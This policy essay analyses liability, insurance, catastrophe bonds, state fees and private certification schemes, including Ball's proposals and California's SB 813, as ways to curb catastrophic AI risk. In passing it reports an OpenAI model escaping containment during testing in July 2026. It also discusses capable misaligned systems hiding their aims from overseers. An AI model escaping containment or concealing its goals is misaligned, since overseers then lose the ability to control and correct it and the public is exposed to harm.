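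Some precedents do support high ratios. In 1993, in *TXO v. Alliance*, the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages where the actual damages were $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury can't punish a company for harming people who are not part of the lawsuit, and nearly all the potential victims of a catastrophe would fall into that group. Weil thinks a statute might satisfy the Court's concern about fair notice, since companies would know the rule in advance. It is less clear that a statute would overcome the limit set in *Williams*.

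Courts would also have to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that they couldn't do this for AI alone, so the change would affect the rest of tort law. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he said that courts had not adopted an earlier argument by Shavell and the economist Mitchell Polinsky for basing punitive damages on deterrence. He puts more hope in legislation. He admits that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, but he argues that liability might look moderate if politicians were seriously considering a ban or a pause on AI development.

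Trout also expects courts to estimate catastrophic risks in an ad hoc way, with widely varying results. A jury that put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 would award $10 billion, while one that put it at 1 in a million would award $100 million. Weil replies that juries already choose between competing experts and that errors don't matter much if they average out. But they average out only if the firm can pay the larger awards. A jury that estimated 1 in 1,000 would award $100 billion, and the firm could pay at most half of that, so high estimates would not fully make up for low ones.

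Model evaluations could help estimate N. Weil suggests testing whether a model can follow a particular route to catastrophe and, if it can, how likely it is to do so. Adding up the expected harm over the known routes would give a minimum for N. The jury would have to decide what a reasonable developer should have estimated when it released the model, without letting the later accident influence the answer. That would be hard for jurors who had just spent weeks hearing about the accident.

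Another option is to set the award by a fixed formula. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed making the award grow with the number of items an incident matches on a checklist of warning signs. Weil finds this formula arbitrary, partly because many of the items don't have yes-or-no answers. He would accept a formula written into a statute if juries could easily estimate its inputs, but in 2024 he didn't think anyone had such a formula.

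US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, but wrongful-death law in almost every state leaves out what life was worth to the person who died. Weil points out that this rule, taken literally, would put the damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero. He doubts courts would go that far but wants legislatures to fix the rule.

Weil argues more broadly that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of the risk's size, and that a jury has the advantage of having seen how the system failed. This is partly right, but some policies need a more precise estimate than others. A jury needs a figure for the expected harm from catastrophe, while a regulator deciding whether to require the $3 million safeguard would need to know only whether that harm was above $6 million.

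A more basic problem is that some disasters may give no warning. If a terrorist gets expert help from a model but fails to build a weapon, nobody is injured and so nobody can sue, even if the terrorist failed only through bad luck. The OpenAI model that escaped during testing in July 2026 came closer to the kind of near miss that Weil has in mind. But if the victim's loss was purely financial, a negligence claim might fail, and a court could not then add punitive damages.

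Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if developers and their insurers expect few near misses. He stresses that no near miss has to happen, as long as companies believe one is likely before any catastrophe. He also thinks that many dangerous systems would reveal that they are dangerous, because they would plan too little ahead to hide it or would try something ambitious and fail. This is plausible for misaligned systems of middling ability, but less so for very capable systems, which could hide their aims, and for deliberate attacks by people.

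Weil also concedes that firms might eliminate small accidents without reducing the chance of large ones. He calls this a Goodhart problem, after the principle that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. He proposes addressing it by giving heavy weight to elasticity, which requires a court to know which precautions reduce which risks. Even the developers of current frontier models often don't know this.

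Trout's last objection is that good lawyers may be a safer investment than safety research. The first example suggests this is a serious worry. Suppose a $100 million legal defence would halve the firm's chance of having to pay the $1 billion. The firm would need the lawyers only if the accident happened, so in expectation the defence would cost $1 million and save $5 million. The safeguard would cost $3 million to save the same amount.

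### Making developers buy insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, in amounts that rise with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do, and the developer could release it only after finding an insurer willing to cover that amount at a price the developer could afford, or raising enough capital to cover the risk itself. This partly addresses overconfidence, because managers who are sure their model is harmless would still have to persuade an underwriter who would lose money by being wrong. Developers would also pay for the risk at release instead of after an accident.

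Insurance can't replace liability in this arrangement, as Weil and Arnold (2025) told California's expert working group in comments on its draft report. A company has very little to insure against if it doesn't expect to lose in court.

The available cover is also too small. Weil said in 2024 that, as he understood it, policies tended to top out at around $10 billion, roughly the value that US agencies would put on 1,000 lives. If a small developer with few assets caused a serious accident, a policy that size would compensate victims who would otherwise have nobody to collect from. For the firm in the example, it would raise the money available to victims from $50 billion to $60 billion, against a loss of $1 trillion. Weil would leave everything above the insurable amount to punitive damages, and would let developers raise that amount by showing that they could buy more cover. But California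 and New York, among other states, don't let insurers pay punitive damages. Unless legislatures changed that rule, insurers there would have no reason to charge for the risk of losses above the insurable amount, which is the part of the risk that matters most.

Insurers have been pulling back from AI. In late 2025, several large American insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Daniel Reti and Weil give two reasons why insurers can't cover extreme AI risks. Underwriters set prices from a stable record of past losses, which doesn't exist for a technology this new, and the losses from a single catastrophe could exceed any one insurer's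 capital.

Compulsory insurance becomes a ban if nobody will sell the required cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how this happened to Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance, so when tankers carrying Iranian oil could no longer get it, they couldn't unload, and Iran's exports collapsed. Weil accepts that a developer that can't find cover or capital shouldn't release its model. But underwriters might refuse to cover a fairly safe model merely because they had no data on it.

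### When do insurers reduce risk?

Insurance can also make accidents more likely. A company that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to prevent them, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) asks when insurers' efforts to prevent accidents outweigh this effect. Insurers have enforced safety codes, inspected their customers and paid for safety research. They have also charged too little for risks to win business, and helped customers comply only on paper or hide information. Schwarcz and Wolff, in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), are more sceptical that insurers will reduce risk, drawing on experience in cybersecurity.

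Trout finds that insurers have the most room to help with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the customer, because market pressure does little to protect bystanders and managers tend to underestimate rare disasters. Insurers also have room to help in frontier AI because companies are racing for market share, many founders are overconfident, and each company pays for safety research that also benefits its rivals. An insurer that covered all of them would gain from research that made any of them safer.

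Trout doesn't expect this to happen without government action, but he warns against a broad insurance mandate that covers routine risks and accepts almost any policy. He recommends a mandate limited to catastrophic risks and a few major developers. It would encourage them to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, so that they couldn't shop around for lax terms. It would also bar "pure captives", insurers owned by the company they insure, because the company would still bear its own losses. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance but did not fund the research.

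A mutual insurer could not cover a trillion-dollar catastrophe, since its money would come mainly from the developers it insures. It would be useful because it would inspect those developers and charge the careless ones more. It would need good information about their safety practices, and outside auditors might provide some of it. It would also have great power over which models reach the market.

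Mark Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026), raises a different worry, that strict liability could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off even if it made AI safer than negligence liability would. Many accident victims already have health insurance or other cover. If developers become liable for many more injuries, their liability insurers will often cover losses that the victims' policies cover too, and the public will pay for both through premiums and higher prices.

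Geistfeld's argument is persuasive for ordinary injuries, such as those from bad medical advice, where most victims have some insurance and the gain in safety may be modest. It is much weaker for catastrophes. A trillion-dollar disaster would also exceed what the victims' insurers could pay, and a small reduction in the chance of one could be worth more than the cost of the duplicate cover. This difference is a reason to limit strict liability to catastrophic risks instead of applying it to every harm AI causes.

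### Catastrophe bonds

Reti and Weil propose raising the missing money on financial markets through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a high yearly return. If a defined AI disaster occurred, the money would go towards the damages and the investors would lose it. Unlike the developer's own assets, this money would still be available if the disaster bankrupted the developer.

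Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year and would demand an extra return of four to six times that. Each year, the developer would therefore pay 10% to 14% of the sum covered. If five developers paid $10 million each, the $50 million would buy $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think regulation, wider participation and growing confidence could raise this to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

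Even $5 billion would cover only 0.5% of the losses from a trillion-dollar catastrophe, so the bonds would have to help mainly by making unsafe practices more expensive for developers. Reti and Weil would tie each developer's payments to an independent index of its safety practices. But if a poor rating raised a developer's payment from $10 million to $15 million, the extra $5 million would be small compared with the hundreds of millions that Reti and Weil say frontier developers already spend each year on safety and compliance. The disclosures that investors would demand before buying the bonds might matter more.

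Defining a disaster is also a problem. Reti and Weil consider three possible triggers for the bonds. A court award would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of resources above some limit, would be fast but hard to define well. Total losses across the industry would avoid disputes over whose model was responsible, but would weaken each developer's reason to be careful. An AI disaster would also probably hit technology shares at the same time as the bonds, a risk to investors that hurricane bonds mostly avoid. Reti and Weil say that if the bonds didn't sell, that would suggest the danger is greater than developers or regulators assume, but it could also mean that investors don't know how to price it.

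Reti has a commercial interest here too, as he runs a startup that measures AI risk.

### The nuclear precedent and the state as insurer

The United States faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private companies were reluctant to build nuclear power plants because an accident could have ruined them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited their liability and required them to show that they could pay up to the limit. Today the operator of a large plant must first buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute up to about $158 million for each reactor, which brings the total to around $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides how to compensate the remaining victims.

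Weil rejects this model for AI because it puts the worst part of the risk on the public. He thinks it was tolerable for nuclear power because regulators knew how to make plants safe, whereas nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. The cap would also weaken deterrence. In the first example, a $16 billion limit would cut the firm's expected payment for the catastrophe from $500,000 to $160,000. But even without a cap, that payment would be only 5% of the expected harm. A fund that reliably paid victims might therefore be worth some loss of deterrence if another rule gave the firm a reason to be careful.

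Trout draws a more favourable lesson from nuclear power. He thinks the law should make developers strictly and exclusively liable, as it effectively does with nuclear operators, so that victims wouldn't have to work out which of many suppliers and users to sue. He points out that the government already insures society against catastrophes in practice, because it can't credibly promise to leave the victims without help or let a vital industry collapse. Companies that expect a rescue have less reason to be careful, and at present they pay nothing for this protection.

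Trout would therefore make the state the official insurer of last resort and charge developers for the cover. The government has done this for nuclear operators, but it set their fees by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator could not lower its fee by running the plant more safely. In Trout's programme, developers above a threshold of effective computing power would pay a fee for each training run, based on the estimated risk. For the release in the first example, the part of the fee that covers the catastrophe would be $10 million. The firm would owe it whether or not a near miss occurred, so the programme would not depend on warning shots.

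To set the fee, the government would survey experts, including the developers themselves, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and also predicts what the others will answer. The government pays more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. Experts then maximise their expected payment by answering honestly, as long as they believe most of the others are honest too. Developers would have a reason to understate the risk, so the government could leave out a company's own answers when calculating that company's fee. It would also fine companies for colluding.

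The fees would help pay for safety research, with the government adding more to projects that many developers supported. Weil acknowledges in *The limits of liability* (2024) that liability alone does not produce enough of the goods that benefit everyone, and this funding would address that problem.

Trout recommends making the fee a function of effective computing power. If the fee depended only on that, two developers training equally large models would pay the same however careful they were, which is the flaw he finds in the nuclear fees. The survey method also rewards experts for being honest rather than accurate, and they could all be honest but wrong. Weil doubts that anyone can accurately measure a system's risk before it has failed. If someone could, he says, the government might simply decide whether to allow the system's release.

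Errors in estimating the risk matter less when setting a fee than when making a yes-or-no decision, though. If the experts in the first example put the risk at half its true level, the firm would pay $5 million, which is still ten times what it would otherwise expect to pay for the catastrophe. Trout accepts that no government could pay for human extinction either, but a fee would still give developers a reason to make it less likely, because they would have to pay the fee in advance.

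## How would private certification in return for legal protection work?

The idea of licensing private regulators for AI comes from *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023). Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark co-founded the AI developer Anthropic. They think legislatures and agencies struggle to turn their goals into technical requirements for such a fast-changing technology. They also think that leaving the details to industry standards bodies lets private companies make choices about acceptable risk that ought to belong to voters.

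Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government decides what outcome it wants. This could be a number, such as the rate at which a bank's AI approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars. Private regulators, which can be companies or nonprofits, get licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. Every firm that the government wants to regulate must then hire a licensed regulator, though the firm can choose which one and switch later. The private regulator writes requirements, checks that the firm meets them and, if the government allows it, collects fines.

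An earlier draft, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), set out these same roles for governments, private regulators and the firms they oversee. In both versions, a main purpose is to attract money and talent into new methods of regulation. For example, a private regulator of self-driving cars might collect data from the vehicles and use machine learning to spot behaviour that makes accidents more likely. Hadfield and Clark doubt that the public sector would build such tools. They also expect private regulators to work across borders, with a licence from each government whose firms they oversee.

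Certifiers are supposed to compete on cost but not on quality, because each must achieve the government's outcome to keep its licence. That works only if the government can measure the outcome. Self-driving cars have enough accidents for statistics to reveal a careless certifier, but catastrophes caused by frontier models would be too rare. If five developers use the same certifier for five years, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe, there is an 88% chance that none of them will. If a much better certifier cut the annual risk to 0.05%, that chance would be 99%. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence of which kind of certifier the government had licensed. The government would have to measure something else, such as how often expert testers get past a model's safeguards, and certifiers could then save money on safety work that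 the test didn't measure.

### Ball's proposal of April 2025

Ball took much of his inspiration from Hadfield and Clark but made three large changes. Developers would choose whether to join, the private bodies would write the safety standards themselves, and certified developers would get protection from lawsuits. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that has since turned the idea into model legislation, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

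A legislature would first create a commission to license the private bodies. In a federal version, the heads of agencies with expertise in AI would sit on it alongside members appointed by Congress and the President. A state might use its attorney general and the leaders of its public research universities. The commission would assess whether an applicant had the technical skill to do the work and was independent of the industry. Ball would not give it broad rulemaking power, because he worries about mission creep and political interference.

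Each licensed body would publish technical standards for safety and security. To get a certificate, a developer would have to show that it met them, and the body would then audit it once a year. In return, the developer would get its safe harbor against misuse claims, which the body could withdraw if the developer stopped complying. The commission would periodically audit the private bodies and decide whether to renew their licences. It could revoke the licence of a body that behaved negligently, for example by ignoring a developer's violations.

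A developer's decision to join would depend mostly on how much it expected to lose from lawsuits. If certification cost $10 million in fees and $15 million in extra safeguards, a developer that expected misuse claims to cost it $30 million a year would join, but one that expected to lose only $5 million would stay out, however dangerous its models were.

Ball regards the choice between certification and ordinary tort liability as a kind of market test. Some people think tort law reduces harm better and less intrusively, and he would let firms compare the two systems for themselves. But their choices would show only which system developers prefer. The people who might lose their right to sue would have no say, and a certifier could attract every developer in the country because its standards were weak.

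Ball accepts that the private bodies would have trouble staying independent, because many people qualified to run them would come from frontier companies and might still own their former employers' shares. He suggests making staff sell these shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards, and limiting the proportion of staff with an industry background.

### What the safe harbor would cover

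A developer would lose its protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Gross negligence is an extreme lack of care. In the pathogen case, a certified developer that had carelessly overlooked a way around its safeguards would owe the victims' families nothing. If its testers had found the weakness and its managers had knowingly released the dangerous model anyway, the families could sue for recklessness. They could also sue if the company had hidden the test results from its certifier. Because the certificate would free the company from liability for ordinary carelessness, the public would rely on the certifier to prevent it.

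The safe harbor would not cover a developer's own use of its models, so a certificate would not have protected OpenAI from tort claims over the model that escaped during testing in July 2026, although such claims might fail for other reasons. Claims under consumer-protection and civil-rights statutes would also survive, so state attorneys general could still sue a certified company for misleading the public. The effect on suits like *Raine*, in which OpenAI says the boy who died had misused ChatGPT, is less clear, because courts would have to decide whether "misuse" includes harm that users do to themselves.

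Ball also offers softer versions. One would limit the safe harbor to incidents below a certain size, such as $500 million of property damage or some number of deaths. This threshold isn't a cap on damages, because victims of misuse could collect nothing from a certified developer for incidents below it. For larger incidents, the protection would either disappear or be reduced to a rebuttable presumption.

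In the pathogen case, a developer with a full safe harbor would save nothing in damages by buying the $20 million package of safeguards, so it would have little financial reason to buy it unless its certifier insisted. If protection disappeared above $500 million, a developer that skipped the package would again face a 1% chance of owing up to $10 billion, depending on what the victims could prove. This version seems clearly better for catastrophic risk because it keeps the threat of a lawsuit for the largest harms. It also spares developers many smaller suits, though it does nothing about harms too large for the company to pay for.

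A practical problem is that someone has to estimate the damage before anyone knows whether the victims can sue, when the amount is usually established through a lawsuit. Ball says a statute would need to name a neutral third party to make the estimate.

Another version would replace the safe harbor with a rebuttable presumption for every tort claim, whatever the size of the harm. Ball expects some developers would then not join.

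### The lenient certifier

If developers can choose their certifier, they may all choose the most lenient one. Ball's main answer is to make a certifier's clients share the consequences when it fails. In his example, Company A and Company B are considering Regulator C, known to be the most lenient body in the market. If they join and one of B's models, poorly overseen by C, causes a major harm, the commission can revoke C's licence. Company A then loses its legal protection too, even if it did nothing wrong. Both companies can foresee this, so each has a reason to choose a stricter body.

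To illustrate when this works, suppose C's leniency saves each client $20 million a year, and each client has a 5% chance per year of causing a harm that exposes C's negligence. Suppose also that losing protection would cost a client $500 million.

| Clients of Regulator C | Chance that at least one exposes C in a year | Chance that the commission then revokes the licence | Expected yearly loss per client |
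|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 100% | $49 million |
| 5 | 23% | 100% | $113 million |
| 5 | 23% | 10% | $11 million |

If the commission is sure to act, joining C is a bad deal with two clients and a worse one with five, because each client is then exposed to the mistakes of four others. But if those five are the whole frontier industry, the commission may not dare to act. Revoking C's licence would expose every leading American developer to lawsuits at once, during what Ball calls a heated competition with China, and each new client makes revocation harder. If developers think there is only a one-in-ten chance that the commission would revoke the licence, they expect to lose $11 million and save $20 million by joining C, so they all join.

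So the threat is credible against a small certifier but much less so against a dominant one. Even against a dominant certifier it would have some credibility, because the 2025 scheme is voluntary. Developers that lost their protection could keep releasing models under ordinary tort law, as they do today, so the commission wouldn't be shutting them down.

How much they would lose depends on whether revocation would also remove protection for harms that had already happened, which Ball's outline leaves open. If it did, Company A could face years of old claims because of someone else's failure, so a commission might be reluctant to revoke. Otherwise, A could move to another certifier and might lose very little.

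Ball admits that revocation is "a blunt instrument" and wants the commission to reserve it for serious misconduct. But his outline gives the commission no milder penalty. Only the private body can remove a single developer's protection, and a lax body is the least likely to do so. The threat would be more believable if the commission could fine C, remove only B's protection, or give A a few months to find a new certifier.

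Having several certifiers would also help, but there may be too few customers to support them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that, at this scale, government assessment could be faster and more independent. Even if three certifiers shared five developers, at least one would have two of the world's most important AI companies as clients.

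### Published criticisms and Ball's replies

Before the April paper, Ball published a broader version on his blog that would have protected certified developers from all tort claims in a participating state. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, commented on a shared copy, Ball replied to some of the comments, and Brundage published the exchange as *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal*. Brundage thought the plan had many appealing features and might be politically realistic, but they didn't reach a conclusion. He wrote that he wasn't sure he endorsed all of his own comments, partly because Ball's replies were so thoughtful.

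Brundage later founded AVERI, a nonprofit that calls for independent safety audits of frontier models. Fortune (2026) lists Fathom among AVERI's funders. Brundage told reporters that large businesses might demand audits before buying AI models, to check that they work as promised and carry no hidden risks. If so, developers might agree to audits without protection from lawsuits, and victims wouldn't have to give up any of their right to sue. But customers mostly care about risks to themselves. A bank that buys a model for its call centre has little reason to pay for an audit of whether the model could help a stranger make a pathogen.

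The policy writer Anton Leicht supports Ball's general approach, but his *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'* raises three problems with the blog version. He worries most about a company that believes it is about to release a system that will transform the world. Such a company might not care about lawsuits, because it would expect the world to change completely before any court ruled. It could leave the scheme just before the release that mattered most. Leicht concludes that the government would still need the ability to examine models and step in before release, and he fears it would let that ability weaken once private bodies seemed to be handling the problem.

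This is a serious flaw in a voluntary scheme. Liability alone has the same flaw, but a scheme meant to reduce catastrophic risk should do better. Requiring certification would at least stop companies from leaving.

Leicht also expected national security concerns to interfere with private certification. A government might exempt its favoured developers from private oversight on the grounds that their secrets are too sensitive to share. Or it might require certifiers to meet expensive security standards, which would keep new certifiers out of the market and let officials decide in practice who could compete. The first possibility looks more realistic now that the federal government has its own review of frontier models, which began in 2026 and includes a partly classified testing programme.

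Leicht's remaining objection is that developers would have no reason to join the scheme unless they still feared tort law. He thinks that without a special exit for AI companies, political pressure might eventually improve tort law for everyone. Ball replied that he "rejects the casino" of seemingly random liability. Leicht answered that the proposal depends on preserving that system, because the threat of being returned to it keeps developers in the scheme, and that companies working on other new technologies would still be subject to it. Leicht's argument is stronger, because Ball's reply explains why a developer would want to escape tort law but not why lawmakers who think the system is that bad should leave it unchanged for everyone else.

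The Institute for Law & AI's more basic objection is that developers would typically choose and pay the bodies that certify them. Like Weil, it would require developers to carry liability insurance. Ball answers this kind of worry with the rules on independence and the threat to Regulator C's licence. Both depend heavily on a commission willing to be tough.

### What changed in June 2026

Ball returned to the subject in June 2026 with the essay *What Should Be Done*. He had since worked in the White House and was about to join OpenAI, though he wrote that the proposal was his own. He was now responding to the federal government's review of new models, which he considered a licensing system without known standards. He wanted auditors who could give companies and the public more certainty.

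The auditors would check whether frontier developers follow the safety frameworks they already have to publish under the laws of California, New York and Illinois. They would also examine how each company governs the use of its own models to build better ones. Ball expects this work to absorb a growing share of the companies' computing power, and outsiders can't easily see it.

Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, who also defends negligence liability, had argued for this focus on companies in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). They proposed applying the rules to any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing. The rules could then cover risks that have little to do with any particular model, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system or a rival stealing a secret training method. An audit of the company might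 have examined the containment measures that failed at OpenAI in July 2026, whereas a check on a model just before its public release would have come too late.

Ball still wants private bodies to do the auditing. They could offer technical experts higher salaries and more computing power than a government agency can, and they might develop new methods such as continuous audits run partly by AI. He also thinks foreign governments would be more likely to trust a private auditor than a US government agency. The government would license the auditors, and its security agencies would keep testing models for the threats they understand best.

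The biggest change is that Ball is now open to requiring developers to be certified before they can work at the frontier. If certification stayed voluntary, the reward could be a safe harbor, or the government could agree to buy models only from certified companies. He expects large corporations to avoid uncertified labs anyway and insurers to be wary of them.

| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball, 2025 | Ball, 2026 |
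|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Government sets the outcomes, and private regulators choose the methods | Private bodies | At first, developers themselves, in their safety frameworks |
| Must firms take part? | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| What the private body checks | Whether the firm meets requirements designed to achieve the outcomes | Whether the developer meets the body's own standards | Whether the company follows its framework, and how it governs its internal AI research |
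| Reward for certification | None needed | Safe harbor for misuse by others | Permission to operate, a safe harbor, government contracts or easier access to insurance |

Ball raises the objection that the auditors would only be checking whether a company keeps its own promises. He replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard for frontier AI. He argues that the leading labs are in the best position to try, their frameworks will improve with experience, and there isn't much time. After a few years, auditors who had worked inside several labs might agree on best practices, and either they or a government agency could then write a common standard.

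That is a reasonable argument for using the frameworks as a starting point, but a much weaker one for attaching a safe harbor to them. In the pathogen case, a developer could write a framework that left out the $20 million package, follow it and pass the audit. If the certificate protected the developer from the families' claims, it would in effect have set the conditions for its own immunity. The 2025 version avoided this problem by having the private body set the standard. Under the 2026 version, it would be safer to require certification, or to reward it with government contracts, without limiting the families' claims.

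Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes its model differently. The government sets safety standards based on outcomes, as Hadfield and Clark proposed, and licensed organisations compete within them. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a member of Fathom called verification an "independent crash test" of the products, not an audit of whether a lab had kept its word. A crash test could catch a dangerous model that complied with a weak framework. But someone has to decide in advance what counts as passing, which Ball thinks nobody can yet do well.

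The revision also makes the problem of Regulator C harder to solve. Ball suggests that one body might specialise in cyber risks, another in biological risks and a third in how labs use AI to improve AI. If each field had only one auditor, every developer would depend on it. If certification were also compulsory, revoking that auditor's licence could stop the whole industry from operating, whereas under the 2025 scheme it would only have exposed developers to lawsuits. A government would be even more reluctant to revoke the licence, so it would need smaller penalties, and probably a public body that could take over the audits temporarily.

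Ball thought the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, contained something very close to his idea. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, reached the House in July 2026. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed verification organisations, which would report to federal overseers.

### Standards without a safe harbor

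Private bodies can also set standards without licences or legal immunity. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue for voluntary standards written by consensus among companies, academics and civil society groups. Organisations that work this way developed Wi-Fi and the basic protocols of the internet. Under the proposal, the government would punish companies that falsely claimed to follow a standard, and it would keep regulation in reserve in case companies adopted only weak standards.

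Under this approach, the families in the pathogen case would keep their right to sue. The developer could tell the jury that it had followed a widely accepted standard, which would be evidence of reasonable care but wouldn't decide the case. The families could reply that the standard was too weak. A company would still benefit from following a good standard, and the public wouldn't have to trust a certifier enough to give up its claims.

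Mueller and Yoo would also object to the outcomes that Hadfield and Clark want governments to set. They doubt that regulators can find simple performance measures for AI, as they can for air pollution, because AI's risks are too varied.

Companies adopted Wi-Fi because their devices were worth more if they could connect to everyone else's, but a safeguard against biological misuse costs money and brings its developer no such benefit. Mueller and Yoo accept that some AI standards will impose costs without an immediate reward, and that companies may move to organisations that write lenient ones. They expect bad publicity and the fear of regulation to deter companies from doing so. If the industry did move to a lenient organisation, they suggest, the academics and civil society groups left behind could write a stricter standard, and companies that ignored it would face a public backlash.

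That could work for a fault the public can see and understand, such as a hiring tool that discriminates. It is much less likely to work for an obscure weakness in a model's biological safeguards, which the public might not hear about until someone had exploited it. Ball's certifiers would at least have a duty to look for such a weakness every year. Under Mueller and Yoo's approach, a developer could decline to adopt the standard without consequence unless regulators stepped in or someone was harmed and sued.

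## What did California's SB 813 propose, and what became law?

The first AI version of California's SB 813 would have protected certified AI from lawsuits, but the version that became law lets the state approve AI evaluators that no developer has to hire. State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill in February 2025 to regulate how long occupational therapists must keep their records. On March 26 he replaced the text with an AI bill that had a lot in common with the proposal Ball published in April. Fathom, where Ball was then a fellow, sponsored the bill, which in California means it promoted the bill from outside the legislature.

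### The liability shield of 2025

The March text, in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2025), required the Attorney General to designate at least one "multistakeholder regulatory organization", or MRO. Later drafts called these bodies independent verification organizations, or IVOs. An applicant had to submit a plan for auditing AI systems and addressing dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously. The Attorney General would judge the plan but could not change it. Designation would last three years, and an MRO would certify developers that took "heightened care" and followed best practices.

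In return, certification gave defendants an affirmative defense. A company sued for personal injury or property damage could defeat the claim by showing that an MRO had certified the AI at the time of the injury, even if the victim proved that the company had been careless. The only exception was for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on April 29, described the effect as "immunity" and called the protection "near total", though the bill itself did not use the word "immunity".

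The March draft's shield was much wider than Ball's. Ball would let the families in the pathogen case sue a reckless developer, but the draft would have barred their claims unless the misconduct was intentional. The draft would also have protected businesses that used a certified system, and its protection was not limited to cases of misuse.

The draft also weakened Ball's main safeguard against lenient certifiers, the threat that their clients would lose protection if the certifiers lost their status. Protection would have depended only on whether the AI was certified when the injury happened, so if the Attorney General later revoked a certifier's status, its clients would still have been protected against claims for earlier injuries.

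McNerney agreed to weaken the bill's liability protection at the April hearing, and the committee then approved the bill 10-0. The May 1 version replaced the affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, and it no longer protected other businesses. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a victim could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it.

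This gave developers very little protection, since victims suing for negligence need such evidence anyway. In the pathogen case, an expert's testimony that a competent developer would have bought the $20 million package of safeguards might have overcome the presumption. The presumption could have helped a developer end a weak lawsuit early, but the shield had lost most of its value five weeks after McNerney proposed it.

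The bill stalled when the Appropriations Committee held it on May 23, 2025. In its analysis, the committee had warned of unknown costs to the state Department of Justice and of more complex court cases, but the bill's official history doesn't include a reason for the decision. There is therefore not enough evidence to conclude that the liability shield alone stopped the bill.

### Who objected to the shield, and who objected to new standards?

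The Judiciary Committee's staff liked the idea of independent experts checking developers, but thought the liability shield would make AI less safe. In their example, a company buys a certified system for its fleet of self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If one kills a pedestrian, the victim's family can't recover damages from the company or the developer. The staff also pointed out that a business using a certified system would have a reason not to look for dangers, since it would lose its protection only if it had caused harm intentionally.

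They expected certifiers to compete by lowering their standards, and noted that the only penalty for a bad certifier was losing its status. An MRO would also have audited its own independence. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, told the committee that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify as MROs. The staff's summary described Fathom as "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO". This was a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show whether the scheme would have worked.

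The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that the shield was unnecessary. It said that a company could already tell a court it had followed an MRO's standards if they were good, and that victims shouldn't lose their rights because of poor ones. Three public interest groups, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and TechEquity Action, also asked McNerney to remove the shield, and objected to giving private bodies so much regulatory power with so little direction from the legislature.

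Business groups had different complaints. The California Chamber of Commerce thought the Attorney General's office lacked the technical expertise to approve certifiers, and that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" were too vague. TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted California to use established standards bodies instead of creating new ones. Both worried that the scheme left out people from industry. In the letters the committee quotes, neither group objected to the shield, which would have benefited their members, but neither supported the bill.

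The only registered supporters at that point were Fathom and 21 individuals, including academics and other experts who argued that AI changes too quickly for ordinary agencies to regulate. No AI developer was on the list, even though the shield was meant to persuade developers to accept oversight.

### The 2026 rewrites

On January 5, 2026, McNerney replaced most of the bill and removed the presumption. The January text had no section on liability. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) still includes a cost estimate based on the presumption, but the estimate was left over from the previous year.

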